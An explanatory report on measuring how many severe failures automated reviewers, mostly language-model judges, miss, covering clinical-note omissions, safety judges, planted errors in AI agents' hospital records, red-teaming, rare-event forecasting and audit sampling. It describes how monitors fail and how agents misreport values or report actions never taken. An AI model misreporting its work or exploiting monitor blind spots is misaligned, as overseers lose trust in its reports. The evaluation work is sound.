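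Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that were identical except for one change. In 293 pairs they removed a fact from one note, such as a drug allergy, and in another 202 they added or altered one. The judge read a note and the transcript of the consultation. They tried eight versions of the judge, all using the same model from the GPT family. Some versions asked only whether the note was accurate, and others also asked whether it was complete. Some called for a yes or no, and others for a score out of ten. Half asked once, and half asked eight times and combined the answers.

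The first measure was how often the judge scored a flawed note below its intact copy, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was missing a fact.

In a hospital, the judge must assess each note without an intact copy to compare it with. None of the eight versions of the judge detected omissions well enough this way to be useful. The most sensitive version flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the intact ones. The version that ranked the pairs best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, which is close to flagging at random.

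Fox and colleagues take their explanation from AbsenceBench, a test by Fu and colleagues that uses ordinary text. A language model attends to pieces of the text it is given, and an omission leaves no text to attend to. When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever they had removed something, the models recovered much of the lost performance. A reviewer can't add such markers without first finding the omissions.

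Telling the judge to look for omissions, asking it repeatedly and letting software rewrite the prompt mostly changed how many notes it flagged, without making it much better at picking the right ones. Replacing one vague question with many specific ones did help. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one appeared in the note.

Fox and colleagues used two methods to check notes for missing facts. The first used separate steps to extract the facts, grade their importance, check each against the note and flag the note if any critical fact was missing. The second used a single prompt, written by optimisation software, that told the model to list the facts and check them one by one. This prompt worked only when the model could reason before answering.

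| Judge | Ranking: added or altered content | Ranking: omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags intact notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, one verdict per fact | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
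| Single prompt with room to reason | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better of the two methods missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. The method with separate steps also became worse at ranking notes with added or altered content. That makes sense because it checks whether facts from the consultation appear in the note. Detecting both kinds of error requires a second check, since a physical examination that the scribe invented would pass the first.

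How Fox and colleagues combined the judge's verdicts greatly affected how many notes with omissions it caught. They first averaged the verdicts into a score for how much of the consultation the note covered. Each consultation had about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changed the average, and the judge caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. When they instead used the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact, the judge caught 20.6%, with the same false alarm rate of 2.1%.

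Both methods did better on critical omissions, with the single prompt catching 59% and the separate steps 40%. If one note in 100 lacked a critical fact and the rest were intact, then in 10,000 notes the single prompt would flag about 59 of the 100 bad notes and about 620 good ones. A clinician would open 11 or 12 notes for each real omission. That seems a reasonable amount of work for finding a missing allergy, though about 41 bad notes would still go unflagged.

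A physician on the research team reviewed ten of the facts that had triggered a flag, without knowing how the software had graded them. All ten were clinically relevant, but the physician called only one critical at first, and six after seeing more of the context. If the software grades too many facts as critical, stricter grading would reduce the false alarms but might also lose some correct flags.

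Some omissions got past every practical method. The single prompt flagged 4 of 57 notes where the fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere, compared with 80 of 150 where the fact was gone completely. The misses in the first group may matter less because a careful reader could still find the fact, but a hurried one might check only the section where it belongs.

The false alarm rates also depend on the notes. The single prompt's rule was to flag any note that scored below 10 out of 10, which worked because intact notes in the test almost always got a 10. Among real notes from commercial scribes that a review panel had cleared, only 56% got a 10, so the same rule would have flagged the other 44%. A hospital therefore could not simply copy the published threshold, but the method still beat the best of the original eight judges once the researchers chose a new threshold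 for these notes.

Fox and colleagues built their test by listing facts from transcripts, then found that listing facts from transcripts works best, so the test may favor that method. They reply that a cruder fact-checking method, with its own prompts and its own list of facts, ranked the omissions just as well. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the method with separate steps and the best ordinary judge had disagreed, and the physician agreed with the method with separate steps every time. That physician was one of the authors, which weakens this evidence. The researchers' company also runs a commercial judge, which gives them an interest in the subject, but they tested it and reported that it ranked omissions at 0.52, barely better than guessing.

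People may not catch more omissions than the best of these methods. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the false statements planted in them. The task was different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that human reviewers miss both kinds of error about equally, while judges miss mainly omissions. Adding a human reviewer might therefore help more with omissions than with false statements.

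### Where judges do better

In the same experiments, language-model judges did well on errors that are present in the text. When allowed to reason, the judge using the single prompt in Fox and colleagues' test scored 0.98 at ranking notes with added or altered content below the unaltered versions. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, caught about 85% of the wrong diagnoses in the CLExEval test when given the correct ones for comparison.

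A ranking score of 0.98 doesn't mean that a judge catches 98% of errors. Fox and colleagues also tested the best of their eight original judges on clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, all of which were wrong statements rather than omissions. The judge's ranking score was 0.83. When it judged texts one at a time, with a false alarm rate of 10%, it flagged 51% of the texts that contained an error. It had no source document to check the texts against, and might do better with one.

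Stronger judges also seem to catch omissions better. To keep costs down, the original eight had to answer without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues let one of them reason at length, its ranking score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. They also ran one of the prompts, unchanged, on a Gemini model. That model flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and 1% to 4% of the intact ones, which none of the original eight could match. It reasoned before answering, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the gain. Judges may keep improving on omissions as models improve. But reasoning seemed to help with added and altered content as well, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close.

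Judges can also have high recall when checking for unsafe responses to harmful requests. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) sent harmful requests in English and Hausa to three of the strongest models at the time. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each response was safe. Two safety experts independently labelled 270 of the responses (Cohen's kappa 0.69), and the judge caught about 87% of those the experts considered unsafe.

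This setting was easier than most. Every request was harmful, so the judge mainly had to decide whether the model had complied, and about 72% of the responses were unsafe. According to Said and Sani, the responses the judge missed involved subtler harms. The same judge could have much lower recall on a service where the rare, severe cases are mostly subtle. Its confidence scores would be little help in detecting this, since they averaged 0.99 across the study even though the judge disagreed with the experts on 13% of the responses the experts checked.

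### Headline figures that hide misses

The 87% recall doesn't appear in Said and Sani's paper. They report a false negative rate of 9.6% and describe it as the judge missing one violation in ten, which would mean a recall of about 90%. But they calculated the 9.6% by dividing 26 misses by all 270 responses, not just the unsafe ones.

The paper doesn't give the number of violations, but its other figures reveal it. The judge raised 10 false alarms, and its precision was 94.4%. If $C$ is the number of violations it caught, then

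$$\frac{C}{C + 10} = 0.944, \quad \text{so } C \approx 169, \quad \text{and the miss rate is } \frac{26}{169 + 26} \approx 13\%.$$

The paper's false positive rate of 3.7% has the same problem. The paper divides the 10 false positives by all 270 responses, although only about 75 were safe. Dividing by the safe responses gives a rate that is also about 13%.

This mistake distorts the miss rate fairly little here, because most of the responses were violations. With rare harms, it would make the miss rate look far too low. The reviewer in the million-item example misses 20% of the harmful items, but dividing its misses by all the items would give a "false negative rate" of 0.002%. Even a reviewer that missed all 100 harmful items would have a rate of only 0.01%. When a reported false negative rate is very low, it is worth checking what the researchers divided by.

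A language-model judge's high agreement with people can also hide misses. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example. Reynolds wrote 18 prompts that test whether a model can tell an instruction it should follow from text that only contains one, such as a quoted command. Three small models answered each prompt. Reynolds labelled the 54 answers, then had one of the three models judge them all, including its own.

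On safety risk, the judge agreed with Reynolds 72% of the time. But Reynolds had labelled only 11 of the 54 answers risky, and the judge labelled none of those 11 correctly. A judge that called every answer safe would have agreed 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.14, which is at least a sign that something is wrong.

Reynolds then repeated the exercise with two other judges, each with and without a description of a good answer. The results for whether an answer broke its instructions about what was allowed show that agreement and recall can be only loosely related. The last row shows a judge that approves everything.

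| Judge | Had a description of a good answer | Agreement with Reynolds | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7-flash | yes | 88.9% | 3 of 7 |
| glm-4.7-flash | no | 87.0% | 3 of 7 |
| mistral:7b | yes | 72.2% | 5 of 7 |
| mistral:7b | no | 70.4% | 4 of 7 |
| mistral-small:24b | yes | 92.6% | 6 of 7 |
| mistral-small:24b | no | 75.9% | 3 of 7 |
| Approves everything | – | 85.2% | 0 of 7 |

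Someone choosing a judge by agreement would prefer glm-4.7-flash to mistral:7b, although mistral:7b found more of the violations. The largest judge did best on both measures with the description, but found half as many violations without it. With only 18 prompts, that drop might be partly luck, but a company that tests its judge on cases with known answers could easily overestimate how well the judge will do on new ones.

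The largest judge also had the highest agreement on whether the model had completed its task. When it had the description, it labelled every answer a success or a failure. It reached that agreement by getting most of the common cases right, but it missed all 11 answers that Reynolds had labelled partial successes.

These results are not reliable estimates of how well judges work in general, because the judges were small models run on a local computer and there were only seven violations. Reynolds wrote the prompts, the descriptions and the labels, and some of the labels are debatable. In one test, a model refused to reveal a secret word but repeated it while explaining the refusal. A reviewer assessing what the model was trying to do would pass that answer, while one checking for leaks would flag it.

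Simple rules did surprisingly well on the same 54 answers. A check that relied partly on searching for particular words put 11 answers in its highest-priority group, including all seven violations, though Reynolds had the advantage of knowing which words to look for. The check also gave low priority to 8 of the 18 answers that had wholly or partly failed their task, because no single word showed that they had failed.

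## How are test sets built when severe failures are too few to collect?

Reynolds's comparison of judges depended on seven violations, far too few to rank the judges reliably. Finding more by reading ordinary traffic is slow when only one item in 10,000 is severe. Researchers therefore reuse past incidents, ask experts to write cases, attack a system until it fails, or plant errors in correct material. These methods produce enough cases to calculate recall, but the cases are often easier to catch than the ones a reviewer would miss in real use.

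### Where the severe cases come from

Duplicate reports in drug safety are an extreme example of the shortage. Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, and the same patient's case often arrives more than once, which inflates the counts. Duplicates aren't severe cases, but they are at least as hard to collect for a test. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), gives the example of a database of one million reports, 10% of which have a duplicate. Two reports picked at random from it have a 1 in 10 million chance of being duplicates of each other.

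The easiest way to get positives for a test set is to use ones that people have already found. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, tested a program that searches the World Health Organization's database for duplicate reports. They used known duplicates from agencies in the United States, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, plus some of their own. The program's recall on drug reports ranged from 40% to 86% across the sets.

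The agencies had found their duplicates in different ways. For one American set, two safety reviewers had labelled the duplicates within groups of related reports. For the other, the agency's own software had proposed duplicates and one reviewer had confirmed them, so the set lacked any pair the software overlooked. Nearly all the pairs from the three European agencies came from a field in which a report gives the identifier of an earlier version. Those pairs were unusually easy for the program because it reads the same field, so Barrett and colleagues also measured recall with that field hidden. Other pairs were unfairly hard because the agencies hold details that the shared database leaves out, and without them a person couldn't have recognised some of the matches either.

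A test set built from past incidents also favours the reviewer that found them. Suppose a company considers replacing the reviewer in the million-item example and tests a new one on the 80 severe cases the old one caught. The new reviewer flags 72 of them, or 90%, while the old one scores 100% because the test includes only cases it caught. But if the new reviewer would also flag 15 of the 20 cases the old one missed, it would find 87 severe cases to the old one's 80, and the test would lead the company to keep the worse reviewer. Complaints and lawsuits can add some of the missing cases, but only those that somebody noticed.

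Experts can write cases that no reviewer has met, as Jafari and colleagues did with their imaginary users. But experts can write only about dangers they have thought of, and a case written to illustrate a danger will probably make that danger fairly clear. CIOMS recommends that the people who label test cases preferably not know which model is under test, and that developers settle their design before they see the test set. Reynolds, who wrote both the test and the labels, had no such separation.

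Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can produce severe failures quickly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a determined search can find failures too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss failures that matter, because it searches over the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the worst input. A collection of successful attacks therefore shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. A reviewer that recognises attacks may do worse with an ordinary user who says something alarming without trying to trick anyone.

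### Too many positives, and too few hard ones

Norén and colleagues warned that test sets for rare events can have an unrealistic share of positives or too few difficult positives. CIOMS, whose working group included Norén, explains that the first fault mainly distorts precision and the second distorts recall.

On a test set where half the items are severe, the reviewer in the million-item example would have a precision of nearly 99%, because 80 of every 81 flags would be correct. The same reviewer's precision in the full stream is 0.8%, because the stream has about 10,000 harmless items for every severe one.

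A model's recall doesn't depend on the share of positives in the test set, provided that the positives are equally hard. *Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* tested software that warns people with diabetes about low blood sugar, which occurred in about 4% of cases. On an evenly balanced test set, the same models scored markedly higher on measures that combine precision and recall, but their recall stayed stable. *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports* found that recall for the most severe category of hospital incidents was 82.8% on a balanced test set, and 84% and 82.6% on two sets with a realistic mix. Human reviewers' recall does fall when positives are rare, because of the prevalence effect.

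Measuring precision at the real prevalence is fairly easy. CIOMS recommends running the reviewer on a random sample and having people label everything it flags. Barrett and colleagues gave their program random pairs of drug reports until it had flagged 100, which took about 20 billion pairs. A doctor judged 54 of them to be true duplicates, a precision of 54%. This needed only 100 labels, but developers have to repeat it whenever they change the model. The method also can't measure recall, because nobody looks at the pairs the program didn't flag.

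Running two programs on the same stream of random pairs can show which has the higher recall, even when the number of true duplicates in the stream is unknown. Barrett and colleagues compared an older program with a new one this way. The older program found 1.85 true duplicates per billion pairs and the new one found 2.63. Because both programs searched for the same duplicates, the new program's recall was about 40% higher. Those rates come from only 41 and 54 true duplicates, so some of the difference may be luck.

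A lack of difficult positives is harder to notice. Developers often use a shortcut, such as a keyword search, to find more positives for a test set. CIOMS warns that this can inflate recall, because the set is less likely to include cases that are hard for the model to identify. Suppose that 80 of the 100 severe cases in the million-item example are obvious and 20 are subtle, and that the reviewer catches 76 of the obvious ones and 4 of the subtle ones, for a true recall of 80%. If the keyword search finds only obvious cases, measured recall will be 95%, and nothing in the test set will show that the subtle cases are missing.

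Both CIOMS and Norén and colleagues recommend looking at individual cases as well as the totals. CIOMS uses the example of software that removes patients' names from medical reports. Leaving in a full name that follows "Mr" is worrying even if overall recall is high, because the name was easy to detect. Leaving in "AF" is less worrying, because even an expert may be unable to tell whether the letters are someone's initials or short for atrial fibrillation, a heart condition. Reading the cases that the software got right is also useful, since high recall means little if they were all easy.

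### Planting errors in correct records

Researchers can plant errors themselves, a method software engineers call fault injection. They then know exactly where each error is and what the correct version looked like. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) uses this method to test language-model judges on the work of AI agents in a simulated hospital record system. The agents look up laboratory results, record measurements, and order drugs, tests and referrals.

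Ghafouri began by collecting correct records. Two AI agents each attempted 315 tasks twice, for 1,260 runs in total. Ghafouri chose 137 that had passed both the grader that came with the tasks and a stricter rule-based checker. The checker verifies, for example, that the agent had the right patient and looked up the required laboratory result before placing an order. For tasks without a suitable run, Ghafouri scripted correct records from the reference solutions, adding 56 for a total of 193.

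Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies of these records, each with a single error from one of eight types. Another 60 copies had a harmless edit, such as reordered fields or an extra zero at the end of a decimal. These controls could reveal a judge that reacted to any change.

Six open-weight language models separately judged every record under eight combinations of instructions and information. Some combinations included only the task and the agent's final answer, while others also included the agent's actions, the data the record system returned, and the agent's reasoning. The models gave 32,112 verdicts in total.

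The main score compares each faulty copy with its correct original:

$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n} = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty copy}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{correct original})$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $b_{10}$ is the number in which the judge flagged only the faulty copy, and $b_{01}$ is the number in which it flagged only the original. A judge that flags everything has 100% recall but a $\Delta$ of zero.

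There were only 12 of the most severe errors, and all were of types that left the agent's final answer unchanged. A judge given only the task and the answer received the same text for the faulty copy as for the original, so it could not have detected any of the 12. Yet when Ghafouri asked for an overall verdict, the judges flagged 89% of these faulty copies and 56% of the correct originals.

$\Delta$ was −0.01 across all the errors that left the answer unchanged. It had to be close to zero, because the judges were reading identical text. More informatively, $\Delta$ was only 0.01 for the errors that did change the answer. A wrong laboratory value can look as plausible as the right one to a judge without access to the record.

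The judges did much better with more information. These averages are for instructions to check each step:

| What the judges saw | $\Delta$, answer unchanged | $\Delta$, answer changed | Most severe errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 21% | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0% | 39% |
| Also the data the system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 3% | 7% |
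| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

When the judges could see everything, $\Delta$ was 0.75 across all errors. Judges who could not see the patient's data (second row) missed none of the 12 most severe errors, but they flagged 39% of correct records. Someone who looked only at misses of the most severe errors would still choose that setup. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value, perhaps because they found its explanation persuasive.

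Like balanced accuracy, $\Delta$ gives recall and false alarms equal weight. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges by this measure, caught 85% of the errors and raised false alarms on 3% of the correct records. The larger gpt-oss 120B scored slightly lower, catching 96% of the errors but raising false alarms on 14% of the correct records. A hospital that worries mainly about misses might prefer gpt-oss 120B if it has enough staff to check the flags.

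Ghafouri also compared the judges with the rule-based checker. In the last column, an error counts as caught if most of the six judges flagged it.

| Planted error | Copies | Caught by checker | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Decision to order or not contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
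| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the errors. They caught every error of seven of the eight types, so the ones they both missed must all have been misreported values, about 12 of the 60 errors of that type. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe", and in nine of them the judge had acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but gave a verdict of "safe" anyway. The original grader, which had the reference answers, caught 91% of all the errors but accepted all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check.

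The 97% is probably higher than a hospital would get. The checker's rules cover five of the eight error types, and it caught every error of those types. It might miss a larger share of errors from someone who had never seen the rules. Ghafouri also gives no false alarm rate for the combination. The checker could not raise a false alarm on the correct originals from the agents' runs, because Ghafouri had kept only runs that the checker had passed.

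In practice, where errors are rare, most warnings would be false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. At the 0.01% prevalence of the million-item example, about one in 300 would be correct.

The study provides the least evidence about the most severe errors, since only 12 were at the highest level. Ghafouri assigned severity by rule, and no clinician reviewed the results. For example, a dose ten times too high was placed at the highest level, and a dose ten times too low at the level below. Nine of the 12 errors were overdoses, two involved an ignored laboratory result, and one involved a wrong code. With all the information available, five of the six judges caught all 12. The sixth, MedGemma 27B, a model with extra medical training, missed four of the nine overdoses.

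For the five judges with no misses, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0%. This is an artefact of the method, which repeatedly resamples the data. Resampling 12 successes can only produce more successes. A better upper limit is the miss rate $m$ at which a judge would have only a 5% chance of catching all 12:

$$(1-m)^{12} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } m \approx 22\%.$$

A judge with a perfect score on these errors could therefore still miss about one in five future severe errors. This estimate assumes that future errors will resemble these, which were mostly tenfold overdoses of potassium or magnesium.

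### Seeding live work

Researchers can also plant errors in live work. Airports do this through threat image projection, which adds fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Because an airport knows how many fake weapons it has shown each screener, it can calculate that screener's recall, which it couldn't do from the few real weapons that turn up.

A company could test an automated reviewer in the same way, as long as it removed the seeded cases before they reached a user. This would test the whole system, including what happens after the judge's verdict. At the company with the food-ordering agent, a seeded conversation about an ignored allergy could have revealed that the release gate didn't use the judge's verdicts.

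Seeding needs many cases to give a precise answer. The 30% miss rate in the mammogram study came from only 50 seeded cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 44%. To show that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of severe cases, a company would have to seed about 300, and the reviewer would have to catch them all. The cases must also be new to the reviewer. If developers use them to improve the software, or screeners learn to recognise the fake images, recall on seeded cases will rise without any improvement on real ones.

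### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether planted bugs can stand in for real ones. They call a program with a small planted bug a mutant, and they judge a set of tests by how many mutants it catches. In *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward suggested that tests able to catch simple errors would also catch most complicated ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues examined the question in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 real bugs that developers had fixed. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, but some real bugs had no counterpart among the mutants. As in the test of CREED, the real bugs were all ones that somebody had already found.

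Ghafouri's data contain a small example of the difference. The grader had accepted 587 of the agents' original runs, and the checker flagged nine of those. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order, but it had never looked up the laboratory result that would have justified the decision. To plant a skipped check, Ghafouri instead deleted the check and left the order in place. Most judges caught 95% of those planted failures, but a missing check may be easier to notice when an order was placed than when none was.

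The grader also rejected 673 of the agents' runs, which would have supplied many natural errors. If the judges had reviewed those runs too, the results could have shown whether recall on planted errors carries over to natural ones. Ghafouri leaves natural errors and combinations of errors to future work.

A planted error can also leave traces, since the rest of the record still fits the correct version. Ghafouri reduced this risk by updating the final answer whenever it mentioned a value that the error had changed. The harmless edits made little difference to the judges' verdicts, so the judges were not simply reacting to signs of editing. But an agent that misunderstands a patient's condition may make several mistakes that fit together, and a judge could find them more convincing than a single wrong number in an otherwise correct record.

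A poor score on planted errors is stronger evidence about a reviewer than a good score. If most judges miss 65% of misreported values even when given the correct value, they are unlikely to do well on subtler errors. High recall shows only that the reviewer can catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

### From a small test set to a large deployment

A test set might contain a thousand queries, while a popular chatbot answers billions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at that scale. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast from small tests how often such failures would occur. They did not forecast how often a reviewer would miss them, but their method relies on an automated reviewer to recognise them.

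Jones and colleagues start by sending the model the same query many times, because a query that gets a safe answer on one attempt may get a harmful answer once in every 10,000. They call the share of harmful answers the query's elicitation probability, $p$. A test in which every answer was safe can still contain useful information, because some queries came closer to failure than others.

The riskiest queries matter most, and a larger deployment will include riskier ones. To forecast how risky, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should often follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries:

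$$\psi(n) \approx c + k \log n$$

Here $\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. The researchers estimate $c$ and $k$ from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives a power law:

$$-\log p(n) \approx C n^{-k}, \quad \text{where } C = e^{-c}.$$

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces a harmful answer one time in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000, so the riskiest query in 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about one time in 60.

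Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were much further off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

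The method did better at forecasting how common high-risk queries would be when the test contained none. Its forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the bell curve's were off by a factor of thousands.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure.

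The largest deployment in these experiments was at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million. The researchers expect this to work, but they couldn't check it. The forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, but people who want harmful instructions may change their approach when one fails. Because the line depends on only ten scores, a few unusual queries in the test can shift it a lot.

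Several papers from 2026 try to measure rare failures more directly. OpenAI has a simulation that estimates how often a model will misbehave in realistic use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that it loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a method called importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They collect $N$ answers from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

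$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(o_i)\,\frac{P(o_i)}{Q(o_i)}$$

Here $h(o_i)$ is 1 if answer $o_i$ is harmful and 0 if not, $P$ is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and $Q$ is the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to give a harmful answer, that answer is given a weight of 1/1,000. This gives an estimate for one query at a time, so it could supply the probabilities Jones and colleagues need while using far fewer samples.

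Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without needing a second one, and periodically shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model itself, training it so that a forecast from a small set of tasks better matches its worst result on a larger set. That could make forecasts more reliable, but a model whose failures are easy to predict doesn't necessarily fail less.

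All these methods need some way to recognise a failure. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or of a keyword within it. This takes little computation, but it misses the same instructions when they are worded differently. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and counted any that contained the keyword, so a safety warning that mentioned the keyword could also count as a failure.

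A grader that catches only 80% of harmful answers of every kind would make the probabilities a fifth too low, which hardly matters when forecasts can be off by a factor of ten. False alarms cause larger errors. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a query with a true risk of one in a million will appear to have a risk of about one in 1,000. If the grader never detects some kind of harm, the measured probability of that harm is zero for every query, and so is the forecast for a deployment of any size.

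## How can anyone measure what an automated reviewer did not flag?

Someone has to check items the automated reviewer passed, because labels on the flagged items give no upper limit on the number of severe cases among the rest. When severe cases are rare, this takes more checking than most teams can do. Several methods reduce the work, but each relies on an assumption about the misses that is least likely to hold for the most unusual cases. Doctors learn of some missed cancers when the patient later falls ill, but a company may never hear about a dangerous answer its chatbot gave.

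### Why flagged items are not enough

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on flagged items alone cannot put an upper limit on the number of misses. Their proof compares two possible worlds. Applied to the million-item example, the first world has 80 severe cases among the 10,079 flagged items and 20 among the 989,921 unflagged ones. In the second, the flagged items are the same, but every unflagged item is severe.

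An auditor who opens only flagged items sees the same items and gives them the same labels in both worlds, so the auditor must report the same upper limit on the number of misses. That limit must be at least 989,921 to be correct in the second world, which makes it useless in the first.

The labels fit both worlds equally well, so an auditor who rules out the second is relying on a belief about the reviewer, even though nobody thinks that world is real. More unlabelled data would not help, since the auditor already knows which items the software flagged. A company that pays people to check every flag will learn its reviewer's precision exactly but nothing new about its recall.

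### What a clean sample proves

Human reviewers can check some of the unflagged items as well. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes the simplest version of this method, for software that searches health records for patients with a particular condition. Clinicians review every patient the software flagged and a random sample of those it did not. If they sample one unflagged patient in 50, each missed patient they find counts as 50.

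The quantity that such an audit limits is the missed share, meaning the share of all items that are severe and unflagged:

$$\text{missed share} = \text{unflagged share} \times \text{rate of severe cases among unflagged items}$$

The team knows the first factor, the share of items that were not flagged, without opening any of them. In the million-item example, that share is 98.99%. Multiplying it by the second factor, the 20 harmful items among the 989,921 unflagged ones, gives a missed share of 0.002% of all items.

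Usually the sample will contain no severe cases at all. As with the judges that caught all 12 of the most severe planted errors, the upper limit is the rate $q$ at which a result this good would have only a small probability $\alpha$, the risk of error that the auditor accepts. For a clean sample of $n$ items, solving $(1-q)^n = \alpha$ gives

$$q_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the limit is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

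Suppose the team in the example checks 1,000 random unflagged items. It will find no severe cases about 98% of the time. Even then, the upper limit on the rate of severe cases is 0.3%, or about 2,960 items in the unflagged pool. Given the 80 severe cases among the flagged items, the reviewer's recall could be as low as 2.6%.

The other 2% of the time, the sample will almost always contain exactly one miss. That miss stands for 990 unflagged items, so the team would estimate recall at about 7%. The estimate is therefore nearly always 100% or 7%, although the true recall is 80%.

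To rule out $m$ or more misses in a pool of $N$ items, a clean random sample needs about $N(1-\alpha^{1/m})$ items. For the 989,921 unflagged items, at 95% confidence:

| Misses to rule out | Clean sample needed | Lowest recall still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | about 3,000 | 7% |
| 100 or more | about 29,000 | 45% |
| 20 or more | about 138,000 | 81% |
| 5 or more | about 446,000 | 95% |
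| any at all | about 940,000 | 100% |

The reviewer in the example would probably fail the test in the third row, because it misses 20 cases and a sample of 138,000 would contain about three of them. To prove a recall of 80%, a team needs a reviewer whose recall is well above 80%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no way of choosing items avoids this much labelling unless the auditor knows something about where the misses are. Suppose 20 misses are randomly distributed in the pool. An auditor who has opened $T$ unflagged items has at most a $20T/989{,}921$ chance of having found one. If $T$ is small, the auditor will usually see the same clean labels whether or not the misses are there. Choosing each item based on earlier labels doesn't help, and neither does labelling every flagged item.

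Suppose the auditor wants at most a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out 20 misses, and at least a 95% chance of ruling them out when there are no misses. If the pool has no misses, the auditor must label at least 44,500 unflagged items on average. The plain random sample of 138,000 is about three times that. Both numbers grow in proportion to the size of the pool divided by the number of misses to rule out, so if a service's traffic doubles, it needs about twice as many labels to rule out the same 20 misses.

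### A small missed share can hide low recall

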